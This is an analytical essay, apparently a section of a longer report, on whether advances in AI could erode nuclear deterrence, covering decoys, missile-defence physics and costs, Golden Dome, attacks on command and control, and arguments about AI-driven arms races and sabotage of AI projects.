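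Press replies that AI systems will become harder to fool than the early ones were. As they train on more data, they should get better at telling decoys from real weapons. More types of sensor would also make a good decoy more expensive. An inflatable launcher may fool a camera, but a decoy that also has the right heat, weight and radar reflection, and travels with the right escort vehicles, starts to cost as much as a real launcher.

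The attacker still has the harder task, because the defender can save its best decoys for a war and they don't have to be perfect. If 100 decoys leave the attacker unsure, it has to either attack them all or leave some alone and risk missing a real launcher. With sightings only minutes old, each decoy would take nine warheads, so attacking all 100 would take 900 extra warheads.

Press adds that even people who doubt AI will expose nuclear forces concede that the officers who operate those forces will feel less confident about them. Because the defender can't inspect the attacker's list of targets, it can't be sure that its launchers are hidden, even if all of them are.

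## Could AI stop retaliation after an attack?

An attacker that missed some of its rival's weapons could still escape retaliation if it shot down whatever the rival fired back, or kept the launch order from reaching the crews.

### The half-hour flight

A missile fired from Russia or China takes up to about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In that time a missile defence has to detect the launch, track the missile, pick out the warheads from everything flying alongside them, and hit the warheads. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains how the problem changes during the flight.

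The missile's engines usually burn for the first three to five minutes of flight. Satellites can easily detect the hot exhaust, so AI has little to add to detection. The difficulty is getting an interceptor to the missile in time. An interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft usually has to be launched within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. China's new silo fields are farther than that from any coast, so stopping their missiles at this stage would require interceptors in orbit.

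An interceptor in low orbit passes over a silo field in minutes and spends most of its time out of range. Todd Harrison, who studies defence budgets at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (2025) that a defence needs roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit for every missile the enemy launches at once. Once the defence has detected the missile, tracked it and decided to fire, an interceptor may have only 120 seconds to reach it.

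If AI cut that preparation by 30 seconds, each interceptor could reach about a quarter farther and cover about 50% more area, so the defence would need only about 640 per missile. But a rival can cancel that gain by building missiles with faster-burning engines. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for its older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15. The defence therefore loses about four times as much time against the newer missile as AI would save.

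After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Ordinary software can predict their path well, because almost nothing but gravity acts on them. But the lack of air makes defence harder, because a balloon coasts along the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms.

Air separates the decoys from the warheads in the last minute, as they fall back into the atmosphere, but light decoys fall behind only in the final ten seconds or so. An interceptor has to be very close to the place under attack to use that separation to pick out the warheads. A battery can therefore protect a city or a command post, but protecting a whole country would take very many batteries.

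### Warheads and decoys

AI could help most with telling warheads from decoys. A warhead cools more slowly than an empty balloon and may wobble differently, and machine learning could combine such clues from several radars and infrared sensors. Suppose a rival launches 20 warheads with 200 decoys. If the defence can't tell them apart, it has to shoot at all 220 objects. If an AI system correctly dismisses 90 percent of the decoys but also dismisses 5 percent of the warheads, only about 39 objects are left to shoot at. However, there is a 64 percent chance that the defence has ignored at least one warhead, which will get through even if every interceptor hits its target.

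The software would also need examples to learn from. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals have good reason to hide their decoys, and could stage misleading test flights to corrupt an American system's training data. American tests have not made up for this. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that the Missile Defense Agency had a good record of hitting warheads, but often in tests that did little to challenge its ability to recognise them.

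The American Physical Society's study, co-chaired by the physicist Laura Grego, describes several countermeasures that need no advanced AI. A rival can break a spent rocket stage into fragments, release light decoys among them, or launch many missiles at once. It can also set off a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to blind the radars and infrared sensors. A successful interception might also blind them if it made the warhead explode.

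The rival can also disguise the warhead instead of making perfect copies of it. If it releases the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon, along with dozens of empty balloons that each carry a small heater, the defence has to tell the balloons apart. No classifier can do that if they all give its sensors the same signals. Better sensors might pick up differences that current ones miss, so AI that speeds up sensor research could matter more here than AI that analyses the readings.

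The American Physical Society considered an attack by either one or ten North Korean missiles and judged that American defences have little capability against it and probably won't gain much in the next 15 years. The study left out the more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces. A sharp AI-driven speed-up in research could make this forecast out of date, as it could the forecasts about submarines.

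### Twenty incoming warheads

If a defence has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each of 20 warheads, the chance that none gets through is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. On average, two would get through. The table shows how quickly the chance of stopping them all falls as the number of warheads grows.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | None of 3 gets through | None of 20 gets through | None of 300 gets through |
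|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 12% | practically zero |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 74% |

An interception rate of 90 percent is a generous assumption. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own. Israel and its partners had advance warning and stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the rest. Those missiles were slower than intercontinental ones and carried conventional explosives, so the defenders could call the result a success even with about ten hits on the ground.

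A first strike would leave the defence with far fewer missiles to stop. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons had only a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. If each weapon is a missile with one warhead, a defence that stops 90 percent of the survivors raises the attacker's chance of suffering no nuclear explosion to 74 percent. In the first-strike formula, the prize would then have to be worth about 360 units instead of 19,200.

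But the defence might fail completely. If the rival's decoys have a 50 percent chance of defeating it, the attacker's overall chance of escaping unharmed falls from 74 to about 40 percent. The attacker would also be relying on a defence it had never used against that rival's missiles.

### The price of stopping a missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, made it a test for missile defence in 1985. He argued that a defence had to be cheaper to expand than the attacking force, or the other side would build more missiles.

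Interceptors in orbit would cost far more than the missiles they are meant to stop. The Congressional Budget Office priced a design that would keep 7,800 of them in orbit to engage ten missiles at once. Each would last about five years, so the United States would need about 30,000 over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* gives the cost of this layer as $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. If a new missile and its silo cost a rival $200 million (an assumed figure), the defender would spend about $370 for every dollar the rival spent.

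Cheaper rockets would hardly help, since launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the cost. Interceptors would have to cost about $67,000 each to match the rival's spending. A Starlink communications satellite, which doesn't have to intercept a missile, costs about $250,000, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*.

Ground-based interceptors do much better. Harrison estimates that a defence needs only two to four for each missile. Decoys push the ratio back up, because a convincing decoy costs far less than the interceptors it wastes.

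A country much richer than its rival may be able to bear an unfavourable cost ratio. The United States, for example, could afford to spend three dollars for every dollar Russia spends. If AI made a country richer still and automated its factories, that country could afford to spend even more.

A first strike can also change the cost ratio. If a strike destroys nine out of ten missiles, a rival that wants one more to survive has to buy ten, for $2 billion. To intercept that missile, the other side would need four ground-based interceptors, which would cost $400 million at an assumed $100 million each, plus the extra warheads for the strike. The interceptors are then cheaper than the missiles. But if the surviving missile releases ten decoys that the defence can't recognise, the defence needs 44 interceptors, at $4.4 billion, and the rival regains the cost advantage. Whether AI can recognise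 decoys could therefore decide which side can afford to keep buying.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend against every kind of enemy, including Russia and China. He later said it would cost about $175 billion and be almost 100 percent effective. AP (2026) reported that Trump expected the shield to be fully operational before he leaves office in January 2029.

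The plan for 2028 is now much smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that the first stage would protect against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike meant to kill America's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, the 2028 version could amount to the existing interceptors in Alaska, with a few changes, plus some shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and the headquarters of US Strategic Command.

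Protecting leaders from a surprise attack would help the United States keep its ability to retaliate. It would do far less to remove Russia's or China's ability to retaliate, though their planners will also consider what AI might be able to do by 2035.

The estimates of the cost differ mainly because they describe different systems:

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | The Pentagon's own plan | About $185 billion through 2035 |
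| CBO | A system broadly matching Trump's order | About $1.2 trillion over 20 years |
| Harrison, cheapest option | Defence against drones, cruise missiles and aircraft | $252 billion over 20 years |
| Harrison, most ambitious option | Defence against salvos of hundreds of missiles of all kinds | $3.6 trillion over 20 years |

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) priced a design of its own because the Pentagon had not published one. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein told lawmakers outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building". He may well be right, but CBO's more expensive design still couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. If the Pentagon is building something smaller, it needs a technical breakthrough to do better.

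Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might block North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. The figure probably comes from a $3.6 trillion option estimated by Harrison, an independent analyst. That estimate is about twenty times the official budget, and the option is much more ambitious than the system Winter-Levy described. CBO's $1.2 trillion design fits that description better, since its space layer is meant to counter ten missiles from a regional power.

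Golden Dome's future is in doubt. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported in August 2026 that the programme's head, Guetlein, said it would probably end unless it got extra money. He has also said that the space interceptors won't go ahead if they prove unaffordable, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January have questioned the programme's cost and whether it is needed.

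### Getting around a shield

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Cruise missiles fly too low for many radars to detect. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre on the way to their targets, and a weapon placed briefly in orbit can approach from an unexpected direction. A ship could fire short-range missiles from just off the coast, which would leave the defence very little time.

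Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean to a port. It doesn't need to be fast to deter an attack, because a government that expects to lose a coastal city two days after attacking has nearly as much reason not to attack as one that expects to lose it in half an hour.

A rival could also smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in 2025. This is a desperate option, because the discovery of even one weapon in peacetime could start the war it was meant to prevent, and the rival would have to trust a small team abroad with a nuclear bomb. But a state that expected to lose its missiles might accept those risks. An attacker would therefore need confidence in its border searches and harbour defences as well as its interceptors.

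### Stopping the order

An attacker would not need missile defence if it could stop its rival from launching. To do that, it has to defeat the rival's nuclear command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, lists the functions of command and control as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The American network includes more than 150 systems, among them infrared satellites, radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, command posts and communications links.

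Some parts of a nuclear command system are hard to destroy even if the attacker knows where they are. A few command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them with AI would not help an attacker destroy them. Airborne command posts keep moving, and the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radars. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of cheap satellites to replace the few expensive ones that now carry warnings and orders, leaving far too many for an attacker to shoot down.

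Having many satellites helps less against a fault they all share. In July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours, though thousands of working satellites were still in orbit. Backups of any kind also help less when they share a fault. If a launch order can travel by five independent channels and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one, the attacker has a 59 percent chance of blocking all five. But if the channels all depend on the same flawed software, one intrusion might block them all.

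The seawater that hides submarines also makes them hard to reach by radio. Crews listen for very low-frequency signals and rarely answer, since transmitting could give away their position. A U.S. Naval Institute (1988) article warned that the president's links to missile submarines were few, fragile and one-way, and that a submarine cut off from them would be unable to take part in the war. American crews reportedly still can't fire without information that arrives with the launch order. An attacker might therefore find it easier to stop orders from reaching a submarine than to locate it.

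### What a delay would buy

An attacker might not have to block the order for long. The rival can launch its silo missiles only until warheads land on them, so a delay of 15 to 30 minutes could be enough to destroy them in the ground. A delay of several hours would help the attacker hunt for mobile launchers but do little against submarines. In Stefanick's example of ten hunters and five missile submarines, an extra day of searching gives the hunters less than a 2 percent chance of finding any particular submarine.

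Delay could also make missile defence more effective. Suppose a rival has 100 surviving missiles and would normally fire them all at once, but its damaged communications reach only ten launch crews at a time. CBO's space layer could engage ten missiles, and as the satellites moved, new interceptors would come into range within minutes. The defence might be able to handle a series of these small attacks, even though a single salvo of 100 missiles would overwhelm it.

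### Breaking in

AI would most plausibly help this kind of attack through cyber operations, which might blind a rival's warning sensors or interrupt its orders. Winter-Levy thinks nuclear networks probably have weaknesses, but sees three problems with relying on them.

To disable a country's nuclear forces with a cyberattack, an attacker would first need access to their networks, which are probably among the best protected in the world. Many use old or unusual equipment, or have no connection to the internet. Being offline isn't complete protection, since Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that was also cut off from the internet, but the attacker would need a separate way into each network.

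The attacker also has to keep that access undetected, perhaps for years. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it will fix the vulnerability and look for others. It might also conclude that an attack is coming, and the attacker would struggle to persuade it that the aim was only to gather intelligence.

Testing is as hard here as in the rest of a first strike, because the rival might mistake a trial run on its real network for the start of a war. The attacker has to practise on a copy, which will include any errors in the attacker's knowledge of the network. AI might help reconstruct the missing parts, but it could not reveal a backup radio that no spy had reported.

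Defenders can attack their own networks as often as they like and use AI to find and repair the flaws, but this gives them an advantage only if they do it. A military that takes five years to approve a software update could remain exposed to a weakness long after its own AI found it.

### If the leaders are dead

Nuclear states have prepared for an attack that kills their leaders or cuts them off from their forces. One option is launch on warning, in which a government fires at signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The United States and Russia both keep this option, and the Pentagon believes China is developing it. An attacker that sends hundreds of warheads at missile silos therefore has to consider that the silos may be empty by the time the warheads arrive.

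A president would have very little time to decide whether to launch. Satellites would detect the attack within about a minute, but radars would confirm it only later, and after consultations the president might have ten minutes or less. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. The president might well wait rather than risk launching by mistake, but an attacker can't count on that. If the attacker first disabled the warning satellites to gain time, the sudden loss of their signals would itself be a warning.

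Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the British state. A copy goes into a safe on each submarine. To judge whether the state has been destroyed, commanders reportedly check, among other signs, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If a commander concludes that it has, the crew opens the letter. The prime minister may have told them to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put themselves under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so outsiders don't know what any of them contained.

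Cutting Britain's communications would therefore not reliably prevent retaliation, and might prompt the submarine's crew to open the prime minister's letter. An attacker would have to sink the submarine on patrol or gamble on what the prime minister had written.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, so that it could order retaliation even if normal communications failed. Rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads could fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to stop those rockets as well as destroy the command posts.

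People who worked in the Soviet system disagree about whether a human would have made the decision to launch the rockets. Winter-Levy says Perimeter was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the leadership was gone, and some former Soviet officials have given similar accounts. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, said that humans kept the final decision. In his account, leaders had to activate the system during a crisis, and its sensors would then check for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected them and contact with the high command was lost, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Yarynich said that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Some of the conflicting accounts may describe that proposal rather than the system that entered service.

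Yarynich also thought Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths didn't have to launch on a doubtful warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still on duty, but Russia has not published how it works now. An attacker would have to plan both for a system that launches automatically and for one that relies on officers in a bunker. Interfering with the sensors might prevent an automatic launch, but it wouldn't stop officers who had worked out for themselves what had happened.

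### Which is more uncertain?

Attacking command and control is a more uncertain route than missile defence. The physics of missile defence is public, and a rival can count the satellites and radars as they appear. Even if AI designed a much better interceptor, somebody would have to build thousands of them, and the rival would probably have years to respond. A flaw in a launch network could already exist without any visible sign, and exploiting it would not require mass production. Nobody outside a few secret organisations can make a good estimate of how many such flaws there are, or how long an attacker could exploit one before the other side found it.

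This doesn't make a cyberattack a better option for the attacker than a missile shield. The attacker would also be uncertain, and would learn whether its copy of the defender's network was accurate only after starting the war. But the defender can't prove that its network is free of intruders. If a shield can't stop a large salvo, the defender should worry about it less with every missile it adds, but more missiles don't help against an intruder who can keep all of them from receiving the launch order.

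## What if one side advances faster than its rivals can adapt?

The best argument against relying on nuclear deterrence is that AI could leave rivals too little time to respond. Nuclear forces have survived improvements in missiles, sonar and satellites because their owners had years to adapt. For example, warheads from American submarines became far better at destroying hardened silos between 1985 and 2017, which gave Russia three decades to build more mobile launchers and quieter submarines. If AI had made the same improvement possible in three years, Russia would have had less time to respond than a shipyard needs to build one submarine.

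This argument is compatible with nearly everything sceptics say about today's sensors and interceptors. If one side could find its rival's submarines for even two years before the rival learned to hide them again, that might be long enough for a disarming strike. The argument depends on whether a side can turn a lead in AI into working equipment faster than its rivals can protect their forces.

### Pimpale's cost argument

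Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has worked out how the leader might win this race. In Pimpale's view, a disarming strike has never been physically impossible. It has been too expensive, because the attacker has to defeat silos, mobile launchers, submarines and launch on warning all at once, and then intercept whatever survives. AI would change that in five steps:

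1. By the mid-2030s, AI can do most of the design, engineering and paperwork that goes into military hardware.
2. Aerospace hardware consists largely of that kind of work, so its cost falls about tenfold, even without better robots.
3. Only the leader gets the saving. When an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, missile defence is a losing game. If the leader's interceptors fall to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence wins.
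4. The leader can then afford several huge programmes at once. They include radar and laser satellites to look for submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and missiles accurate enough to destroy silos with small warheads.
5. A rival that responds by building more silos and submarines may pay more for each one than the leader pays to defeat it.

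In a longer essay, Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to strike. Running the programmes together matters because each can make up for the others' failings.

However, the prices don't match the forecast. A tenfold fall in cost would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold fall.

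### How far could costs fall?

AI can cut only the part of the cost that comes from work it can do. If that part is half the total, even free AI labour can't cut the price by more than half. The table applies this to a $10 million interceptor, assuming that the defence needs one for each $1 million missile.

| Share of the cost that AI eliminates | New price of an interceptor | Spending on interceptors per dollar spent on missiles |
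|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | $5 |
| 70% | $3 million | $3 |
| 90% | $1 million | $1 |
| 99% | $100,000 | 10 cents |

Pimpale's evidence that the share is large comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies' costs would fall by half to two-thirds. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of building and launching.

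Pimpale thinks much of that cost could be eliminated too, because it includes engineers' salaries and the price of components that other engineers designed. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers research and testing costs, which the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales.

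But a company that sold 100,000 star trackers could spread its engineering costs over all of them, with or without AI. The programmes that threaten deterrence need thousands of satellites and interceptors, so engineering would make up a much smaller share of the price of each. AI saves most on the first copy of a design, so it would lower that price by less. Rocket Lab and Firefly are a poor guide to mass production because they build few rockets and are still developing new ones. A country with enormous factories, such as China, might get much of the saving through mass production without leading in AI.

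Pimpale also cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index ranks industries by how much their work overlaps with what AI can do, which gives little indication of how much cheaper their products would become.

Pimpale's own cost estimate for a shield in orbit is more useful. It is based on 100,000 interceptors weighing a tonne each. Launching them on SpaceX's reusable Starship at a hoped-for $100 per kilogram would cost $10 billion, and building them at $100,000 each would cost another $10 billion. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $160 billion, so the largest saving comes from a cheaper rocket rather than AI.

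Pimpale allows 10,000 interceptors for each missile, so the whole fleet could stop ten missiles fired from one place, at a cost of $2 billion per missile. If a missile and its silo cost the rival $200 million, as in the earlier example, the defender would still spend $10 for every dollar the rival spent. That is far less than the $370 in the Congressional Budget Office's design. With Harrison's figure of 1,000 interceptors per missile, the two sides would spend the same amount.

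However, a superpower that spends more than $800 billion a year on defence could afford $20 billion even if the shield cost more than the missiles, and it would need to stop only the missiles that its first strike had missed. Pimpale's claim that such a shield could become affordable is therefore stronger than the claim that it would be cheaper than the missiles.

### Factories and tests

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor to about $3 million. The silo that holds it costs about $21 million, nearly all of it for manual labour and materials, so the silo would make up seven-eighths of the total cost unless several interceptors shared one. This limit on what AI can save helps the rival, because tunnels, silos and inflatable decoys need little advanced engineering, and a state that is behind in AI can build them for about as much as the leader could.

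The same reasoning applies to time. If a weapon takes four years to design and six to build and test, AI that made the design work ten times faster would shorten the programme from 10 years to 6.4. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

Three researchers from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, think slow construction is a bigger problem for the defender. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that defence planning works only if new equipment arrives about as fast as science creates new threats to it. AI could speed up the science while equipment still takes years to build. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

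They illustrate the faster science with results that AI delivered much earlier than expected. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein shapes would not have become as accurate as those of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, until the 2070s. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that better computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. But both results are calculations, which didn't require anyone to build a factory or test a missile, so they are better evidence for rapid advances in software than for the rapid production of 100,000 interceptors.

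A defender can also adapt without building anything. Within days or weeks, crews can drive mobile launchers out of their garrisons and take more submarines to sea. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison. Pimpale also concedes that defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Staying on high alert for years would wear out crews and equipment and make accidents more likely, but it could get a state through a dangerous period while it built something better.

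Generous and colleagues propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all. The United States has developed several that it never deployed, and AI could help find more. They think constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate indefinitely, at the risk of starting an arms race.

### How long would a rival be exposed?

Suppose the leader needs B years to deploy a new capability. The rival notices after N years and then needs A years to protect its forces. If B is less than N + A, the rival is exposed for N + A − B years. The figures below are invented.

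| Situation | Leader finishes (B) | Rival notices (N) | Rival then needs (A) | Rival exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satellites and interceptors, at today's pace | 8 years | 2 years | 5 years | Not exposed |
| The same, but the leader works twice as fast | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2 years |
| The same, but both work twice as fast | 4 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | Not exposed |
| Secret software, with both working twice as fast | 1 year | 4 years | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |

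Pimpale's argument holds only if the rival doesn't get the speed-up, or gets it much later. That seems doubtful for China, which Pimpale puts about seven months behind the United States in AI. If the leader's satellites and interceptors take four years to build, a rival that gets equally good AI seven months late still has most of that time to use it. Generous and colleagues also point out that open models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best commercial ones.

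The gap could still widen. Pimpale suspects that AI companies stay close to one another largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments might stop that. AI that helps design its successor could also turn a small lead into a larger one. And if AI starts improving twice as fast, a state that stays seven months behind will be missing what used to be fourteen months of progress.

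Russia is more exposed than China. It has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to use open models several years behind the best, because relying on American or Chinese systems would be a security risk. China could offer better models, but Russia would then depend on China to keep its deterrent working.

### Advances that give no warning

In these examples secrecy matters more than speed. A rival can count satellite launches and can usually find a new missile factory, but it can't see better software for analysing data the leader already has. A navy might hold years of sonar recordings containing submarine sounds too faint for any analyst to pick out. New software could use those recordings to map the submarines' habits, with no launch or construction site for a rival to detect.

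AI suits this kind of work particularly well. Generous and colleagues estimate that a team of half a dozen experts might spend about $1 million to produce one promising new idea for breaking a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, using AI makes sense even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work. The method depends on checking answers cheaply. Generous and colleagues list new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the suitable problems, and a navy could test a program on recordings of submarines whose positions it knew.

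During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines by their noise, and the Soviet Union did not realise how exposed they were. It found out partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Soviet shipyards then built much quieter submarines. A rival without such a spy might not discover a similar weakness until a war began.

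A state can look for such weaknesses by running the best available software on recordings of its own submarines. It will find fewer of them if its AI is worse than the attacker's, and it can't know exactly what data the attacker has.

An advantage can't frighten a rival that doesn't know about it. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in the Perry World House essay that secrecy and the opacity of AI make it especially hard to show off AI capabilities as a warning. In Pimpale's account, if the leader builds up openly, the rival may give in without a fight, but will also start work on countermeasures. If the leader builds up in secret, the rival has less chance to prepare, but the leader gains nothing until it fights a nuclear war, and one spy could ruin the plan.

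The leader can reveal its advantage and still use it if the rival would need a long time to remove it. The rival might change a radio procedure in days. But if the leader showed that it could hear every submarine of a certain class, the rival might need more than a decade to replace them, and the leader could make threats for much of that time. Meanwhile, the rival would rely on stopgaps, such as preparing to launch its land-based missiles on warning.

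Keeping the advantage secret could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a rival will accept a 3 percent risk of nuclear war and believes that the leader will accept only 1 percent. Because of a secret breakthrough, the leader expects to lose much less in a war and will actually accept 9 percent. If the rival knew this, it would give way at the start. Instead it holds firm, expecting the leader to back down first, and both sides run a risk of up to 3 percent before the rival gives way.

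### How fast is AI research speeding up?

The best public evidence that AI is accelerating its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

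The estimate relies on an index of test scores, which METR warned may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these self-reports very little weight, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Faster research at a company carries over even less directly to an army's equipment.

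Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. It also reports that the company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 percent increase was not statistically significant.

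The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A few months of data can easily fail to confirm a real 30 percent increase, and 30 percent is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The companies may also differ.

METR and DeepMind studied how fast companies improve AI models, not how quickly a state could threaten its rivals' nuclear weapons. Such a threat would also depend on how fast factories can produce interceptors, how many test flights a new missile needs and how long an armed force takes to adopt new software. A company could double its pace of research without shipyards building any faster. The METR result is more relevant to secret advances in data analysis, which also depend on software and on answers that someone can check. Even there, an intelligence agency would need the right recordings, and its results would not be public.

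### Why a state that is falling behind might act early

A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to fight now, even if a peaceful settlement would be better for both. The political scientist James Fearon described this in 1995 as a commitment problem. The rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger.

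Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 is available this year and 90 afterwards. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything but loses 20 in the war either way, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If it waits, its chance of winning next year falls to one in ten. War would then be worth 9 − 20 = −11, so it would have to accept whatever the rising state offered, perhaps nothing. In that case, even if the rising state hands over everything available this year, peace is worth only 10 to the declining state, less than the 30 it expects from fighting now.

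A permanent equal split would give each state 50, more than either could expect from fighting. They can't agree to it because the rising state will be able to take its rival's share next year. The American officers who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb reasoned similarly.

Nuclear weapons change this calculation as long as the rising state can retaliate. If war would lower the declining state's payoff by 1,000 instead of 20, fighting now is worth −950. Once again, a state that is behind in AI has little reason to start a nuclear war. It has much more reason to look for an attack that would slow the leader's AI without provoking nuclear retaliation.

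Governments don't always act on a threat they see growing. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, and Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb in October 1964, and the United States adjusted. But American officials could expect to remain much stronger than China for decades. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within two years might be less patient.

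The leader might make concessions to avoid such an attack. Pimpale argues that the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the weaker side. But if the alternative is sabotage or war, the treaty benefits the leader too. The leader would have to accept limits that inspectors could verify, because a promise alone would not solve the commitment problem.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

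Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, which would deter each of them from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would start with spying and covert tampering, could move on to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged would have little reason to start it. Its rivals would have good reason to carry out the threat, because they would be in danger whether that government controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

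A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which it could hardly fail to notice, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, when the evidence is less clear. Suppose a state rates the harm of losing its independence at 500 and the harm of reprisals for sabotage at 50. If sabotage were certain to work, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the project was about to succeed exceeded 10 percent. The state might therefore attack even when it thought the project was probably harmless.

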